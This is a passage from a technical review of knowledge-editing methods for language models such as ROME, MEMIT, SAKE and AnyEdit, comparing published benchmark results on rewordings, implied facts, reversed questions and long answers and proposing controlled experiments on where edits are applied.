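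Essence measures how similar the model's text about the subject is before and after the edit, using the prompt "The Space Needle is". ROME scored 27.0 and REMEDI 24.8. Fine-tuning scored higher than both, even though its fluency collapsed to 381.3, so the two-point difference between ROME and REMEDI probably means little. The table also doesn't include a score comparing two samples from the unedited model, which would show how much of the difference in wording comes from random sampling.

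### SAKE against ROME, in two studies

Scialanga and colleagues compared SAKE with ROME on the first 2,000 CounterFact edits, making one edit at a time. Cao and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 120 edits. The table shows both sets of results as percentages.

| Model | Score | ROME, 2,000 edits | SAKE, 2,000 edits | ROME, 120 edits | SAKE, 120 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | 99.6 | 97.0 | 100 | 99 |
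| GPT-2 XL | Generalisation | 73.7 | 84.9 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-2 XL | Specificity | 82.7 | 84.5 | 86 | 83 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Efficacy | 99.95 | 97.7 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Generalisation | 68.2 | 82.0 | 81 | 83 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Specificity | 93.5 | 85.6 | 91 | 84 |

SAKE's generalisation score is almost the same in both studies, but ROME's is much higher in the later one, so SAKE's lead shrinks from 11 to 5 points on GPT-2 XL and from 14 to 2 on Llama 2. With 120 edits, each score has a standard error of up to about 4 points, so the remaining leads could be due to chance. Both studies used the same software library to run ROME, and neither explains why ROME's results differ. On Llama 2, ROME was clearly more specific than SAKE in both studies.

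These numbers are not comparable with the 96.4% generalisation that ROME achieved on GPT-2 XL in 2022, because that test only required the new object to be more probable than the old one, while the later studies seem to require the model to produce the new object. SAKE's specificity of 84.5% is higher than the 78.1% that unedited GPT-2 XL gets under CounterFact's definition. This suggests that Scialanga and colleagues measured agreement with the unedited model, as Cao and colleagues did.

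The comparison with MEMIT was less even, because Scialanga and colleagues applied all 2,000 MEMIT edits at once but started from a fresh model for each edit with the other methods. MEMIT's generalisation was 36.6% on GPT-2 XL and 55.1% on Llama 2, far below SAKE's. Cao and colleagues made the MEMIT edits one at a time. On Llama 2, MEMIT then reached 83% generalisation to rewordings, matching SAKE, and 94% specificity on other subjects, ten points above SAKE. On GPT-2 XL, its generalisation was still only 45%.

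### Implied facts

SAKE's training set can include consequences of an edit, so one would expect larger gains on implied facts. Both studies tested this on Popular. A "two-step question" asks, for example, which currency people use in the city of the Space Needle. A "described subject" prompt replaces the subject's name with a description, such as "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair". The last type asks about another relation of the subject, for which the answer should stay the same after the edit.

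| Model | Prompt | ROME, Scialanga (%) | SAKE, Scialanga (%) | ROME, Cao (%) | SAKE, Cao (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Original | – | – | 96 | 45 |
| GPT-2 XL | Two-step question | 38.6 | 50.0 | 22 | 60 |
| GPT-2 XL | Described subject | 16.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 35 |
| GPT-2 XL | Alias | 52.0 | 54.6 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-2 XL | Other relation | 39.4 | 58.4 | 27 | 38 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Original | – | – | 99 | 47 |
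| Llama 2 (7B) | Two-step question | 27.5 | 44.3 | 20 | 13 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Described subject | 8.3 | 27.6 | 4 | 24 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Alias | 47.7 | 53.3 | 73 | 63 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Other relation | 29.9 | 56.9 | 53 | 48 |

Scialanga and colleagues found that SAKE did better than ROME on every test. When Cao and colleagues reran the comparison, this was still true on GPT-2 XL, but on Llama 2, ROME did better on everything except described subjects. SAKE also produced the edited fact itself for fewer than half of the original prompts, a score that Scialanga and colleagues don't report for Popular. A narrow distance threshold probably isn't the main cause, because Cao and colleagues' multi-layer variant used SAKE's detector and succeeded on 80% of the original prompts in GPT-2 XL and 82% in Llama 2.

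SAKE's lead on prompts that describe the subject without naming it is the only one that appears in both models and both studies. It may come from the difference in what triggers each edit. If the name "Space Needle" is missing from the prompt, the model doesn't produce the key at "le", the name's last token, and ROME's update may have little effect. SAKE can still detect the prompt by its distance from the training prompts.

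SAKE's score for two-step questions on Llama 2 may have fallen from 44.3% to 13% because Cao and colleagues used fewer training examples. They used 10 implied facts for each edit, while Scialanga and colleagues used about 50. On GPT-2 XL, where both used 10, the score didn't fall. However, Cao and colleagues also changed the distance threshold, the regularisation and the language model that wrote the paraphrases, so the smaller number of examples is only one possible cause.

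### Training prompts, the map and the place

The SAKE results help separate some of these influences. ActAdd takes its vector from just two prompts, one leading to the old answer and one to the new. The fixed-vector version of SAKE averages over all the training prompts, and SAKE itself fits the full map to them. All three use the same distance threshold.

| Test | Model | One pair, fixed vector (%) | Many prompts, fixed vector (%) | Many prompts, full map (%) |
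|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact rewordings | GPT-2 XL | 29.8 | 35.5 | 84.9 |
| CounterFact rewordings | Llama 2 (7B) | 33.7 | 40.7 | 82.0 |
| Two-step questions | GPT-2 XL | 26.6 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| Two-step questions | Llama 2 (7B) | 9.6 | 20.8 | 44.3 |
| Aliases | GPT-2 XL | 42.1 | 52.7 | 54.6 |
| Aliases | Llama 2 (7B) | 47.7 | 50.2 | 53.3 |

On rewordings, averaging over many prompts adds only 6 to 7 points, while the map adds more than 40. For two-step questions on GPT-2 XL, the additional prompts account for nearly all of the gain. The two effects can't be separated completely, because the map needs many prompts to estimate its covariance matrices. Scialanga and colleagues also don't specify the layer at which they applied ActAdd. If it wasn't the last layer, the first step in the table also includes a change in where the edit is applied.

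To test whether the same examples would help a weight edit, Scialanga and colleagues gave MEMIT the edit prompt and ten implied facts as eleven simultaneous edits. This mostly did worse than ROME. GPT-2 XL edited this way correctly answered 20.7% of two-step questions and none of the prompts with a described subject. The researchers conclude that optimising over many implied facts hurts the model.

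But this is a poor test of the training data. Most of the eleven edits are about the same subject and therefore share a key, while each asks MEMIT for its own value, such as one for "Paris" and another for "euro". A fairer version would give ROME the full set of prompts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and their desired answers $y_1^*, \dots, y_n^*$, and search for a single value $z$ that works for all of them:

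$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_z(y_i^* \mid p_i)$$

ROME would then write this value with its usual rank-one update. Neither study ran this version, so part of SAKE's lead on implied facts may come from better examples.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of where the edit is made. Even the layer tests by Cao and colleagues cover only the last token and don't include a vector at "le" or a weight edit fitted to the same prompts.

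### Prompts that dispute the new fact

The strongest evidence that the location of an edit matters comes from prompts that contradict the edit. The "objection" prompt contains the question, the new answer, a statement that this can't be right and a request for the correct answer. The "old answer" prompt contains a claim that the old fact is true, an apology that accepts the claim, and the question again. Scialanga and colleagues counted how often the model still gave the new answer across 150 edits.

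| Model | Prompt | New fact in the prompt (%) | ROME (%) | ActAdd (%) | SAKE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Objection | 4.0 | 33.3 | 82.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | Old answer | 3.3 | 14.0 | 80.7 | 98.7 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Objection | 0.0 | 1.3 | 82.7 | 92.0 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Old answer | 4.0 | 23.3 | 98.0 | 98.7 |

SAKE's many paraphrases can't explain most of this advantage, since ActAdd uses a single pair of prompts and still does far better than ROME. A more likely reason is that both activation methods change the computation after the model has processed at least some of the objection. A ROME edit has its main effect at the subject's name, which comes before the objection, so the objection can still shift the prediction at the last position away from "Paris".

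The objection prompt is a weak test, however, because it already contains the new answer. When Cao and colleagues applied a 128-dimensional version of their map only at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, it produced the new answer on 2.5% of the original prompts but on 82.5% of the objection prompts. An edit that almost always fails can apparently still make the model copy the new answer from the prompt. The old-answer prompt has less of this weakness, since the score there was only 4.2%. Scialanga and colleagues also mention long and noisy contexts as a problem for existing methods, but their results cover only these two types of doubt.

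### The same vector as an addition and as a weight change

None of these studies compares all three places with the same facts, training prompts and trigger, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. There also seems to be no test of one factual vector first as a temporary addition and then as a weight update, although the algebra that connects the two is well known. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) writes a ROME edit as a steering vector $\delta = \Delta W\,k$ that the changed matrix adds to the residual stream, where $\Delta W$ is the change to the weights and $k$ the current key. It estimates the edit's effect on the new answer's logit as $u_{o^*} \cdot \delta$. This estimate suits an edit at the last token, but for an edit at "le" it leaves out the attention layers that have to carry the change to the position where the model answers.

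*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) presents a theory that covers both steering vectors and changes to weight matrices, but it is about condensing prompts in general.

The closest experiment is by Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, who use steering vectors to make models safer, more truthful or less long-winded in their reasoning. They take the average difference $v$ between a layer's outputs with and without the desired behaviour. One can add this vector while the model runs, or use it to change the weights. In the second case, each attention head or MLP neuron with weights $W$ and input $h$ receives a rank-one update, which changes its output by

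$$\Delta W\,h = \lambda\,\hat v\,\frac{\hat v \cdot Wh}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat v \rVert}$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. The number $\lambda$ is positive for components that usually write along $v$, negative for those that write against it, and zero for those with only a weak connection. The edit therefore strengthens or weakens what a component already writes in this direction.

Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on other tasks, these weight edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. This doesn't show that weights are a better place to edit than activations, because the methods differ in other ways too. A steering vector has the same effect on every token, whereas the weight edit varies with the input and leaves many components unchanged. The weight edit would also be unsuitable for changing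 a single fact. A component that writes "Seattle" for the Space Needle probably writes it for Pike Place Market as well, so the edit would affect both.

### An experiment that would isolate the place

A controlled comparison would use the same trigger for every method, such as an exact match for "Space Needle". The engineer would then learn one vector at each of these places: the final state at the last token, the residual stream at "le" in several layers, and the MLP output at "le". Each vector would be learned from the same facts and prompts, with a loss like the one proposed above for ROME. New objects should be single tokens, because a longer name would require several edits at the final state but only one at the subject.

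The vectors also need to be equally strong. If one makes Paris lead by 8 logits and another by 2, the first will probably work on more rewordings of the prompt, wherever it is added. The engineer could scale each vector until Paris leads by an average of 5 logits on the original prompts. Any remaining difference on rewordings would then be due to where the vectors are added.

If the same string match triggered every vector, none would be applied to a prompt that mentions only Pike Place Market, and specificity on those prompts would be perfect wherever the vector was added. A second run should therefore apply the vectors to those prompts anyway, at the market's last token or at the end of the prompt, and measure how far Seattle's lead falls. This would separate the specificity of the vector from that of its trigger. The result is known in advance for a fixed vector added after the final normalisation,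 which must change Seattle's lead by the same amount on every prompt, but not for a vector added at the subject.

The next stage would convert in steps the vector $d$ learned at the MLP output into a weight update. $s(k)$ is the share of $d$ that ROME's rank-one update gives to the key $k$.

| What the engineer applies | When | What changes from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at "le" | The text contains the name | – |
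| $s(k)\,d$ at "le" | The text contains the name | The key may not match exactly |
| $s(k_i)\,d$ at every token $i$ | The text contains the name | Other words in the prompt also receive part of the edit |
| The edited matrix | Always | The edit can reach prompts without the name |

The third row is the same computation as loading the edited matrix only when the name appears, so any difference between those two would point to a mistake in the program. If the scores drop only between the third and fourth rows, the weight edit is in the right place but has a problem with when it triggers. If they drop between the first and second, the stored key represents the subject badly on some prompts. Suppose $d$ shifts the answer by 10 logits and an unusual opening reduces the share to 0.8. The weight edit would then shift the answer by only 8 logits and fail on a prompt where Seattle led by 9, although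 the temporary addition would succeed.

MEMIT already has a similar intermediate stage. According to *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), MEMIT first searches for a change to the hidden state at the last subject token that makes the unchanged later layers give the new answer, then calculates the weight update. Scoring the model with the hidden-state change, and again after the weight update, would show how much of the edit's effect is lost between the two stages.

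Such an experiment would need far more than the 120 edits that Cao and colleagues used. If about 80% of rewordings succeed, the standard error of a score is about 4 points with 120 independent edits and about 1 point with 2,000, which is small enough to detect most of the differences in these comparisons.

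## Tests beyond rewording and neighbours

Rewordings and neighbourhood prompts cover only some of the ways people use a fact. Someone may also ask for something that follows from it, ask the question backwards or want a whole paragraph in reply. The predictions below are based on what each edit writes, what triggers it and how much computation follows it. Unless stated otherwise, the final-state edit adds a fixed vector favouring "Paris" when the text contains "Space Needle", the subject vector has the same trigger, and the weight edit is ROME.

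### Other facts about the same subject

With this trigger, the final-state edit also affects "The Space Needle opened to visitors in the year". It makes "Paris" more probable, but the answer should stay 1962 because "Paris" is not a plausible year. The edit is more likely to wrongly change the answer when the answer is a city, as in "The main architect of the Space Needle lived in". A subject vector or a ROME edit can disturb any relation, because the state and the key at "le" are the same whichever question follows.

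ROME's search for a value only requires that "Paris" become probable and doesn't specify how the later layers should get there. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Path Alignment*, argue that the search therefore finds a shortcut, in which the subject alone calls up the new answer whatever the question:

$$P(o^* \mid s, r) \approx P(o^* \mid s)$$

They examined 100 edits in each of GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B. At the start of the search, the gradient of the loss was large at both the last subject token and the last relation token, so the model could have used either. After the edit, they repeated causal tracing and compared each MLP output's effect on the new answer with its effect on the old answer before the edit. The effect grew far more at the last subject token than at the last relation token. Some of this growth is expected, because ROME writes its vector at the last subject token.

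The scores on other relations are better evidence. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits from a version of CounterFact that also includes questions about other facts of the edited subject. They compared ROME with two remedies. RETS, an earlier method from the same group, moves the edit to the last relation token and adds a constraint to protect other subjects. Causal Path Alignment (CPA) still edits at "le" and changes only how ROME finds its value. It first searches for a state at the last relation token, in a layer after the edit, that leads the model to answer "Paris", and then for a value at "le" that reproduces this state.

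| Model | Score | ROME (%) | ROME with CPA (%) | RETS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Other relations | 45.7 | 72.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | Neighbours | 75.4 | 76.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | Other relations | 52.8 | 83.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-J | Neighbours | 79.3 | 82.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Other relations | 70.7 | 92.2 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Neighbours | 82.2 | 84.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | Other relations | 56.9 | 84.5 | 83.2 |
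| Qwen2.5 (14B) | Neighbours | 61.3 | 83.4 | 73.6 |

Liu and colleagues give no scores for the unedited models, so we can't tell how much of the gap to 100% comes from editing. But the differences between methods are large. CPA doesn't change the trigger, so the question about the opening year still receives the whole vector. The improvement must come from a better direction for $d$, as with the corrected vector in the earlier example with two relations. AlphaEdit's results support this reading. Its restricted row vector didn't help, since it scored only 41.2% on other relations in GPT-2 XL, slightly below ROME. With CPA's values, it reached 68.4%.

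However, CPA doesn't fully restore the subject's other facts. On a second benchmark, its score for disrupted answers in GPT-2 XL was 5.7%, compared with 39.1% for ROME, but the average probability of the correct answer was no higher (2.5% against 2.8%), so keeping the new answer out apparently doesn't restore the correct one. The model also doesn't have to use the relation, because attention in later layers can still read "le" directly.

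RETS edits at "of", and as a result it protects neighbours less well than ROME in three of the four models. When Liu and colleagues used only the part of CPA that works at the last relation token, the neighbourhood score fell to about 20–35%. This matches the prediction that an edit at "of" also moves Pike Place Market to Paris.

### Several edits to one subject

Suppose an engineer uses ROME to change the tower's city and then its opening year. If both edits have the key $k_*$, the matrices after each edit satisfy

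$$\hat W_1 k_* = v_1, \qquad \hat W_2 k_* = v_2$$

After the second edit, the matrix returns $v_2$, so the model still places the tower in Paris only if $v_2$ contains enough of what $v_1$ added. The search for $v_2$ targets the year and doesn't check the location.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a benchmark to test several edits to the same subject, because CounterFact averages only 1.1 edits per subject. Theirs has 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. They compared sequences of edits to the same subject with sequences of edits to different subjects in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 (7B), and repeated each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a method closely related to MEMIT) did much worse when the edits shared a subject.

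To test whether later edits were the cause, Duan and colleagues ran sequences of edits in which the last edit had either the same subject as the first or a different one. The first edit scored much lower when the two shared a subject. With MEMIT in GPT-J, the keys for two facts about the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, which fits the explanation from the equations.

Fine-tuning and two other editors were hardly less effective when edits shared a subject. Duan and colleagues conclude that the problem is specific to methods like ROME, but the other methods were less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall.

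Subject vectors should have the same problem. If a match for "Space Needle" adds one vector for the city and another for the year, the model receives their sum on both questions. Training the two vectors together could reduce the interference. SAKE could keep the edits apart if its distance threshold chose the city map for one question and the year map for the other. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

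### Facts that follow from the new one

If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, and people there pay in euros. But Seattle built the tower for its 1962 World's Fair, and the edit doesn't settle whether the fair was also in Paris or the tower was on a different continent from the fair.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for such consequences. One part of it, Popular, appears in the SAKE tests. The benchmark has six criteria: logical generalisation, two kinds of composition with other facts, aliases of the subject, preservation of facts that should stay, and other relations of the subject. Logical generalisation requires the model to fit the new fact into its existing chains of reasoning, and *ChainEdit* (2025) describes it as the hardest of the six.

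RippleEdits scores cover only edits that pass an initial check, so a method that succeeds only on easy facts may get an easier test of their consequences. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed, depending on the condition.

How well a model can use an edit should depend on where the fact comes in the reasoning. Consider two questions:

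- **The edited fact comes first:** "Which currency do people use in the city of the Space Needle?"
- **The edited fact comes last:** "In which city is the tower from the 1962 World's Fair?"

When the prompt asks for the currency, a weight edit or subject vector should work best in an early layer, because the model still needs later layers to get from Paris to the euro. A fixed final-state vector can't help, because it makes "Paris" more likely when the answer is a currency.

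To answer the World's Fair question, the model first has to identify the tower. An edit in an early layer may fail because no key for the Space Needle exists there yet. A deeper edit is more likely to work. The final-state edit has the right output in this case, "Paris", and only needs a trigger that matches the description. SAKE's lead over ROME on described subjects fits this prediction.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction for weight edits in GPT-J. It used 240 questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came last, and prompted the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. In the table, "Direct" means a reworded question about the edited fact itself.

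| Layers edited | Fact first, direct (%) | Fact first, two-step (%) | Fact last, direct (%) | Fact last, two-step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

When the fact comes first, late edits do worse on two-step questions, and the decline is larger than their lower scores on direct questions would explain. The two-step score divided by the direct score falls from 31% at layer 5 to 10% at layer 20. When the fact comes last, the same ratio rises from 5% to 36%. Both trends are in the predicted direction, but even with the edit at the best single layer, the model answers fewer than 30% of the two-step questions correctly.

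*CaKE* (2025) similarly argues that an edit fails if it is applied in a layer before the model has identified the subject or after it has already used the fact. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that the model recalls the fact at the subject token in shallow MLPs for direct questions, but at the last token in deeper MLPs when the fact is a hidden later step. Because the token differs, ROME's stored key may not match even in the right layer.

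The bottom row of the table shows the results of inserting the same fact in six layers. He and colleagues compute each edit separately and then load all six, so "le" can receive several full-strength vectors. This raises the two-step score to 39.8% when the edited fact comes last, but not when it comes first. Copies in deeper layers may help with subjects that the model identifies late. The gain may also come from overproducing the new object. When the edited fact comes last, that object is the right answer, so a model that outputs "Paris" too readily gets these questions right without reasoning.

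Other scores suggest that this bias accounts for part of the gain in two-step accuracy. On the same questions, accuracy on the unedited first step fell from 74.9% with layer 5 alone to 50.1% with six layers, and specificity on 100 CounterFact edits fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. He and colleagues also observe that ROME sometimes gives the edited answer regardless of the question, so the gain probably overstates the improvement in reasoning.

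An engineer can also include related facts in the edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does this with chains of two to four steps in LLaMA3-8B. Each method receives the other changed facts along the chain, but the final question is not used in training. The paper's new method had an average score 9.4% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method, and its lead grew as the chains got longer. As with SAKE's training prompts, the engineer has to know the links in advance.

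When RippleEdits was published, the best-performing method on it was to put the new fact in the prompt. The model can then attend to "Paris" in any layer, for whichever step requires it. An edit at a single layer doesn't allow this.

### Predicting where side effects appear

Baser and colleagues predict side effects with CLARE, which compares two facts' states at the last subject token and needs only one partial run of the model per fact. GradSim, an earlier predictor from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), compares the two facts' gradients, so it has to store a vector as large as the model. On the same pairs of facts, the rank correlation with the shift in the logits was 0.39 to 0.69 for GradSim and 0.80 to 0.92 for CLARE.

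Predictions made at the layer where causal tracing finds that the MLPs' strong effect ends came within one percentage point of those made at the best layer. Tracing may therefore be more useful for finding facts at risk than for choosing a layer to edit. The exact correlations are less certain, because for Llama 3 the comparison of layers reports 0.62 to 0.71, while the main results report 0.80 to 0.88 for what appears to be the same measurement.

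Baser and colleagues then compared all 11,427 facts in their collection. In GPT-J, the fact about Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 to 1,257 others. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined different subjects. Their prompt about Winslet puts the relation first ("The name of the country of citizenship of"), so the state at her name can also reflect the question, and some of these links may come from similar wording.

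CLARE can't distinguish useful side effects from harmful ones. "The Space Needle stands in the country of" and "The Space Needle opened to visitors in the year" have the same state at "le", so their similarity to the edited fact is exactly 1. But the edit should change the country and not the year. The score measures how likely an answer is to change, but not what it will change to.

The method also suits weight edits at the subject better than the other edits, because ROME computes its key from the state that CLARE compares, or one very close to it. For a final-state edit, the similarity of the final states, or of the embeddings that trigger the edit, should be a better predictor. No published test seems to have compared these predictors.

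### Reversed questions and missing names

"The famous tower in Paris is called" doesn't contain "Space Needle", so a string match finds nothing and neither the subject vector nor the final-state vector applies. ROME's matrix is always in place, but no token in this prompt is likely to produce a key close to the stored one. The model should answer "the Eiffel Tower", as before.

A final-state edit could change this answer if its trigger also matched the reversed question. But the engineer would need to replace the vector for "Paris" with one that favours "Space", and perhaps add more for "Need" and "le", because the answer is now the name of a tower. The trigger would also have to avoid matching other questions about famous towers in Paris. This is in effect a second edit, which shares only the intended fact with the first. There seems to be no published test of such an edit.

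Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) test weight edits directly in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, using a benchmark called BAKE. One edit makes Paris the capital of England. The forward question is which country Paris is the capital of, and the reversed question is what the capital of England is. For the reversed questions, they kept only edits for which the unedited model could already give the real answer, here London, so the edit has to displace a fact the model had learned.

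LLaMA-3 (8B) edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 98.45% of the forward questions but only 0.88% of the reversed ones. Most methods didn't even make the desired answer more probable. One would expect this if the edit takes effect at "Paris" and the question mentions only England. IKE, which changes only the prompt, reached 51.78% on reversed questions. With IKE, the last position can attend to "Paris" in the prompt, so the answer doesn't depend on a stored key.

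Many relations have no single reverse answer. Paris, for example, has many buildings. For these relations, Xu and colleagues use yes-or-no questions, which in the running example would be "Is the Space Needle in Paris?" The question contains the subject's name, so an edit triggered by the subject can take effect. The edit may still fail, because ROME searched for a value that makes the model produce "Paris" as the next word, not "yes".

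The missing name may be only part of the explanation. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on a dataset of relations learned a shared structure for a relation and its reverse. In those models, editing one fact also updated its reverse and other facts that depended on it. How a model stores relations can therefore matter as much as the editing method. It is unclear how far this applies to models trained on ordinary text.

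The trigger also matters in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order. These models can in principle answer in both directions, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that an update fitted to one key can still fail to activate on the reversed question. Its remedy is to store keys from both sides of the statement. For the Space Needle, this would mean one key at the tower's name and another in a prompt about Paris.

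### Prompts that bring the old answer back

A model may output "Paris" when asked directly but return to "Seattle" when other text comes before the question. A passage about Seattle could change the state at "le" and give attention at the last position another source of "Seattle".

The first effect should weaken a weight edit, because the key no longer matches as well. A subject vector keeps its full strength, although the later layers may respond to it differently. The second effect can counteract both edits. A final-state edit is applied after both effects, so it fails only if the passage makes Seattle's final lead larger than the edit's shift.

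Xie and colleagues call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the old one after a prefix that mentions the old answer. They tried three such prefixes: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of the old answer, and a question that contains the old fact, such as "Is the Space Needle in Seattle?". The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer on facts from CounterFact. On the plain prompts, efficacy was at least 94.9% for all four methods.

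| Method | Wikipedia summary (%) | Repetition (%) | Question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These rates don't measure how often an ordinary prefix would undo an edit, because Xie and colleagues built the test only from prompts that had already brought back the old answer after a ROME, MEMIT or MEND edit. But they didn't use PMET or AlphaEdit to select the prompts, so the high rates for those two methods show that the same prompts can also undo edits made with other methods.

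In the vector swaps mentioned earlier, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on the plain prompt and inserted states from the run with the prefix. At the last subject token, an early swap made the new answer less probable. In the logit lens, the new answer was also weaker at that token with a prefix, especially in layers 5 to 15, but it still ranked above the old one.

At the last position, a late-layer swap made the old answer more probable than the new one. So the prefix weakens "Paris" at "le", but "Seattle" becomes more probable than "Paris" only at the end of the prompt. When Xie and colleagues zeroed selected late attention layers in the run with the prefix and repeated the swap, the old answer no longer became more probable than the new one.

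They then looked for individual attention heads whose output favoured the old answer and removed them.

| Model | Edit | Old answer, before and after removal (%) | New answer, before and after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | ROME | 57.2 → 35.6 | 16.5 → 20.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 56.9 → 37.4 | 15.7 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ROME | 57.8 → 36.5 | 11.8 → 17.6 |
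| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 57.5 → 32.4 | 12.2 → 26.1 |

The heads contribute, but they can't be the whole cause because the old answer remains ahead without them. Removing the most important directions from the heads' output matrices had a similar but smaller effect.

Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads contain the original knowledge. But the heads may instead copy "Seattle" from the prefix, since a repetition or a question contains the old answer. A head that copies city names would also have output directions that favour "Seattle". A prefix about a third city could help distinguish the two explanations. If the edited model then answers "London", the heads are probably copying, but if it answers "Seattle", the old fact must come from the model's weights.

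Both explanations suggest that a subject vector would do somewhat better than ROME here, because a poor key match can't weaken it, but that late attention could still weaken it. This seems to be untested. SAKE resisted short objections in Scialanga and colleagues' tests, but a Wikipedia summary might move the prompt's embedding beyond the distance threshold. The map would then never run, so the edit would fail even though no later layer can undo it.

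### Long answers

Suppose the edit has to make the model write a paragraph about the Space Needle's history in Paris. A final-state edit needs a new vector for almost every token. An edit at "le" needs only one, because every later position can attend to it. But that vector has to influence a hundred or more word choices, while the text the model has already written adds more and more competing context.

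Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, measured how this affects MEMIT in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They cut texts to different lengths, inserted each one as the answer to a prompt, and recorded how often the edit succeeded. They also used causal tracing to measure how much the prompt influenced the probability of the answer. The success rate and the prompt's influence both fell as the answers grew longer. In a later comparison, MEMIT and AlphaEdit performed much worse when the answer exceeded about 30 tokens.

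Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that a single edited position loses influence over distant tokens. But length alone also makes the task harder. If the model got each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce 74% of 30-token answers perfectly but only 37% of 100-token answers. The probability of any particular long text is also tiny, so a change in the prompt can't move it by many percentage points. The experiment would be more convincing if it showed that the edit's effect on each token's logit shrinks with distance.

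Their method, AnyEdit, divides the answer $Y$ into chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$. For each chunk, it gives the model the prompt $X$ and all previous chunks, then changes the hidden state $h_k$ at the last token before the new chunk:

$$h_k' = h_k + \arg\min_{\delta}\left(-\log P_{h_k+\delta}(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1})\right)$$

AnyEdit then updates the weights so that the model produces these states itself. Each vector has to control only a short, nearby stretch of text.

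The table shows ROUGE-L scores, which measure how many words of the target text appear in the model's answer in the same order. UnKE is an existing method that changes all the weights of one layer by gradient descent, and the last row shows a version of AnyEdit that does the same.

| Method | Llama 3 (8B), original | Llama 3 (8B), reworded | Qwen2.5 (7B), original | Qwen2.5 (7B), reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
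| No edit | 23.7 | 23.5 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| ROME | 23.7 | 22.4 | 31.5 | 28.1 |
| MEMIT | 30.5 | 28.7 | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| AnyEdit | 93.0 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 80.0 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 78.4 | 91.0 | 67.0 |
| AnyEdit, whole layer | 99.7 | 85.8 | 98.8 | 82.6 |

ROME is no better than the unedited model on Llama 3, while AnyEdit reproduces most of the text. But UnKE, which Jiang and colleagues also count as a single-position method, scores above 90 on the original questions in both models. So ROME and MEMIT can't be failing only because they edit a single position. How much of the layer an edit may change seems to matter at least as much. Of the two methods that change a whole layer, the one that splits the answer scores 6 to 8 points higher on the original questions and 7 to 16 points higher on the reworded ones.

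The rewording scores also vary widely. AnyEdit scored 95.6 on reworded questions in Llama 3, oddly higher than its score on the original questions. On a second dataset, based on CounterFact, it scored 95.9 on the original questions but 46.5 on rewordings in the same model. The additional edits increased editing time by about a quarter on average.

AnyEdit also changes what triggers the later parts of the fact, because their keys come from tokens inside the answer and so depend on what the model has written up to that point. If a rewording makes the model start its answer differently, the next key may not match, and the rest of the paragraph could go wrong. A question about a detail from the middle of the paragraph may also fail, because the answer would not begin with the text that precedes that detail. The gap between original and reworded questions on the second dataset fits this prediction,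 but a direct test would have to compare the keys in both cases.
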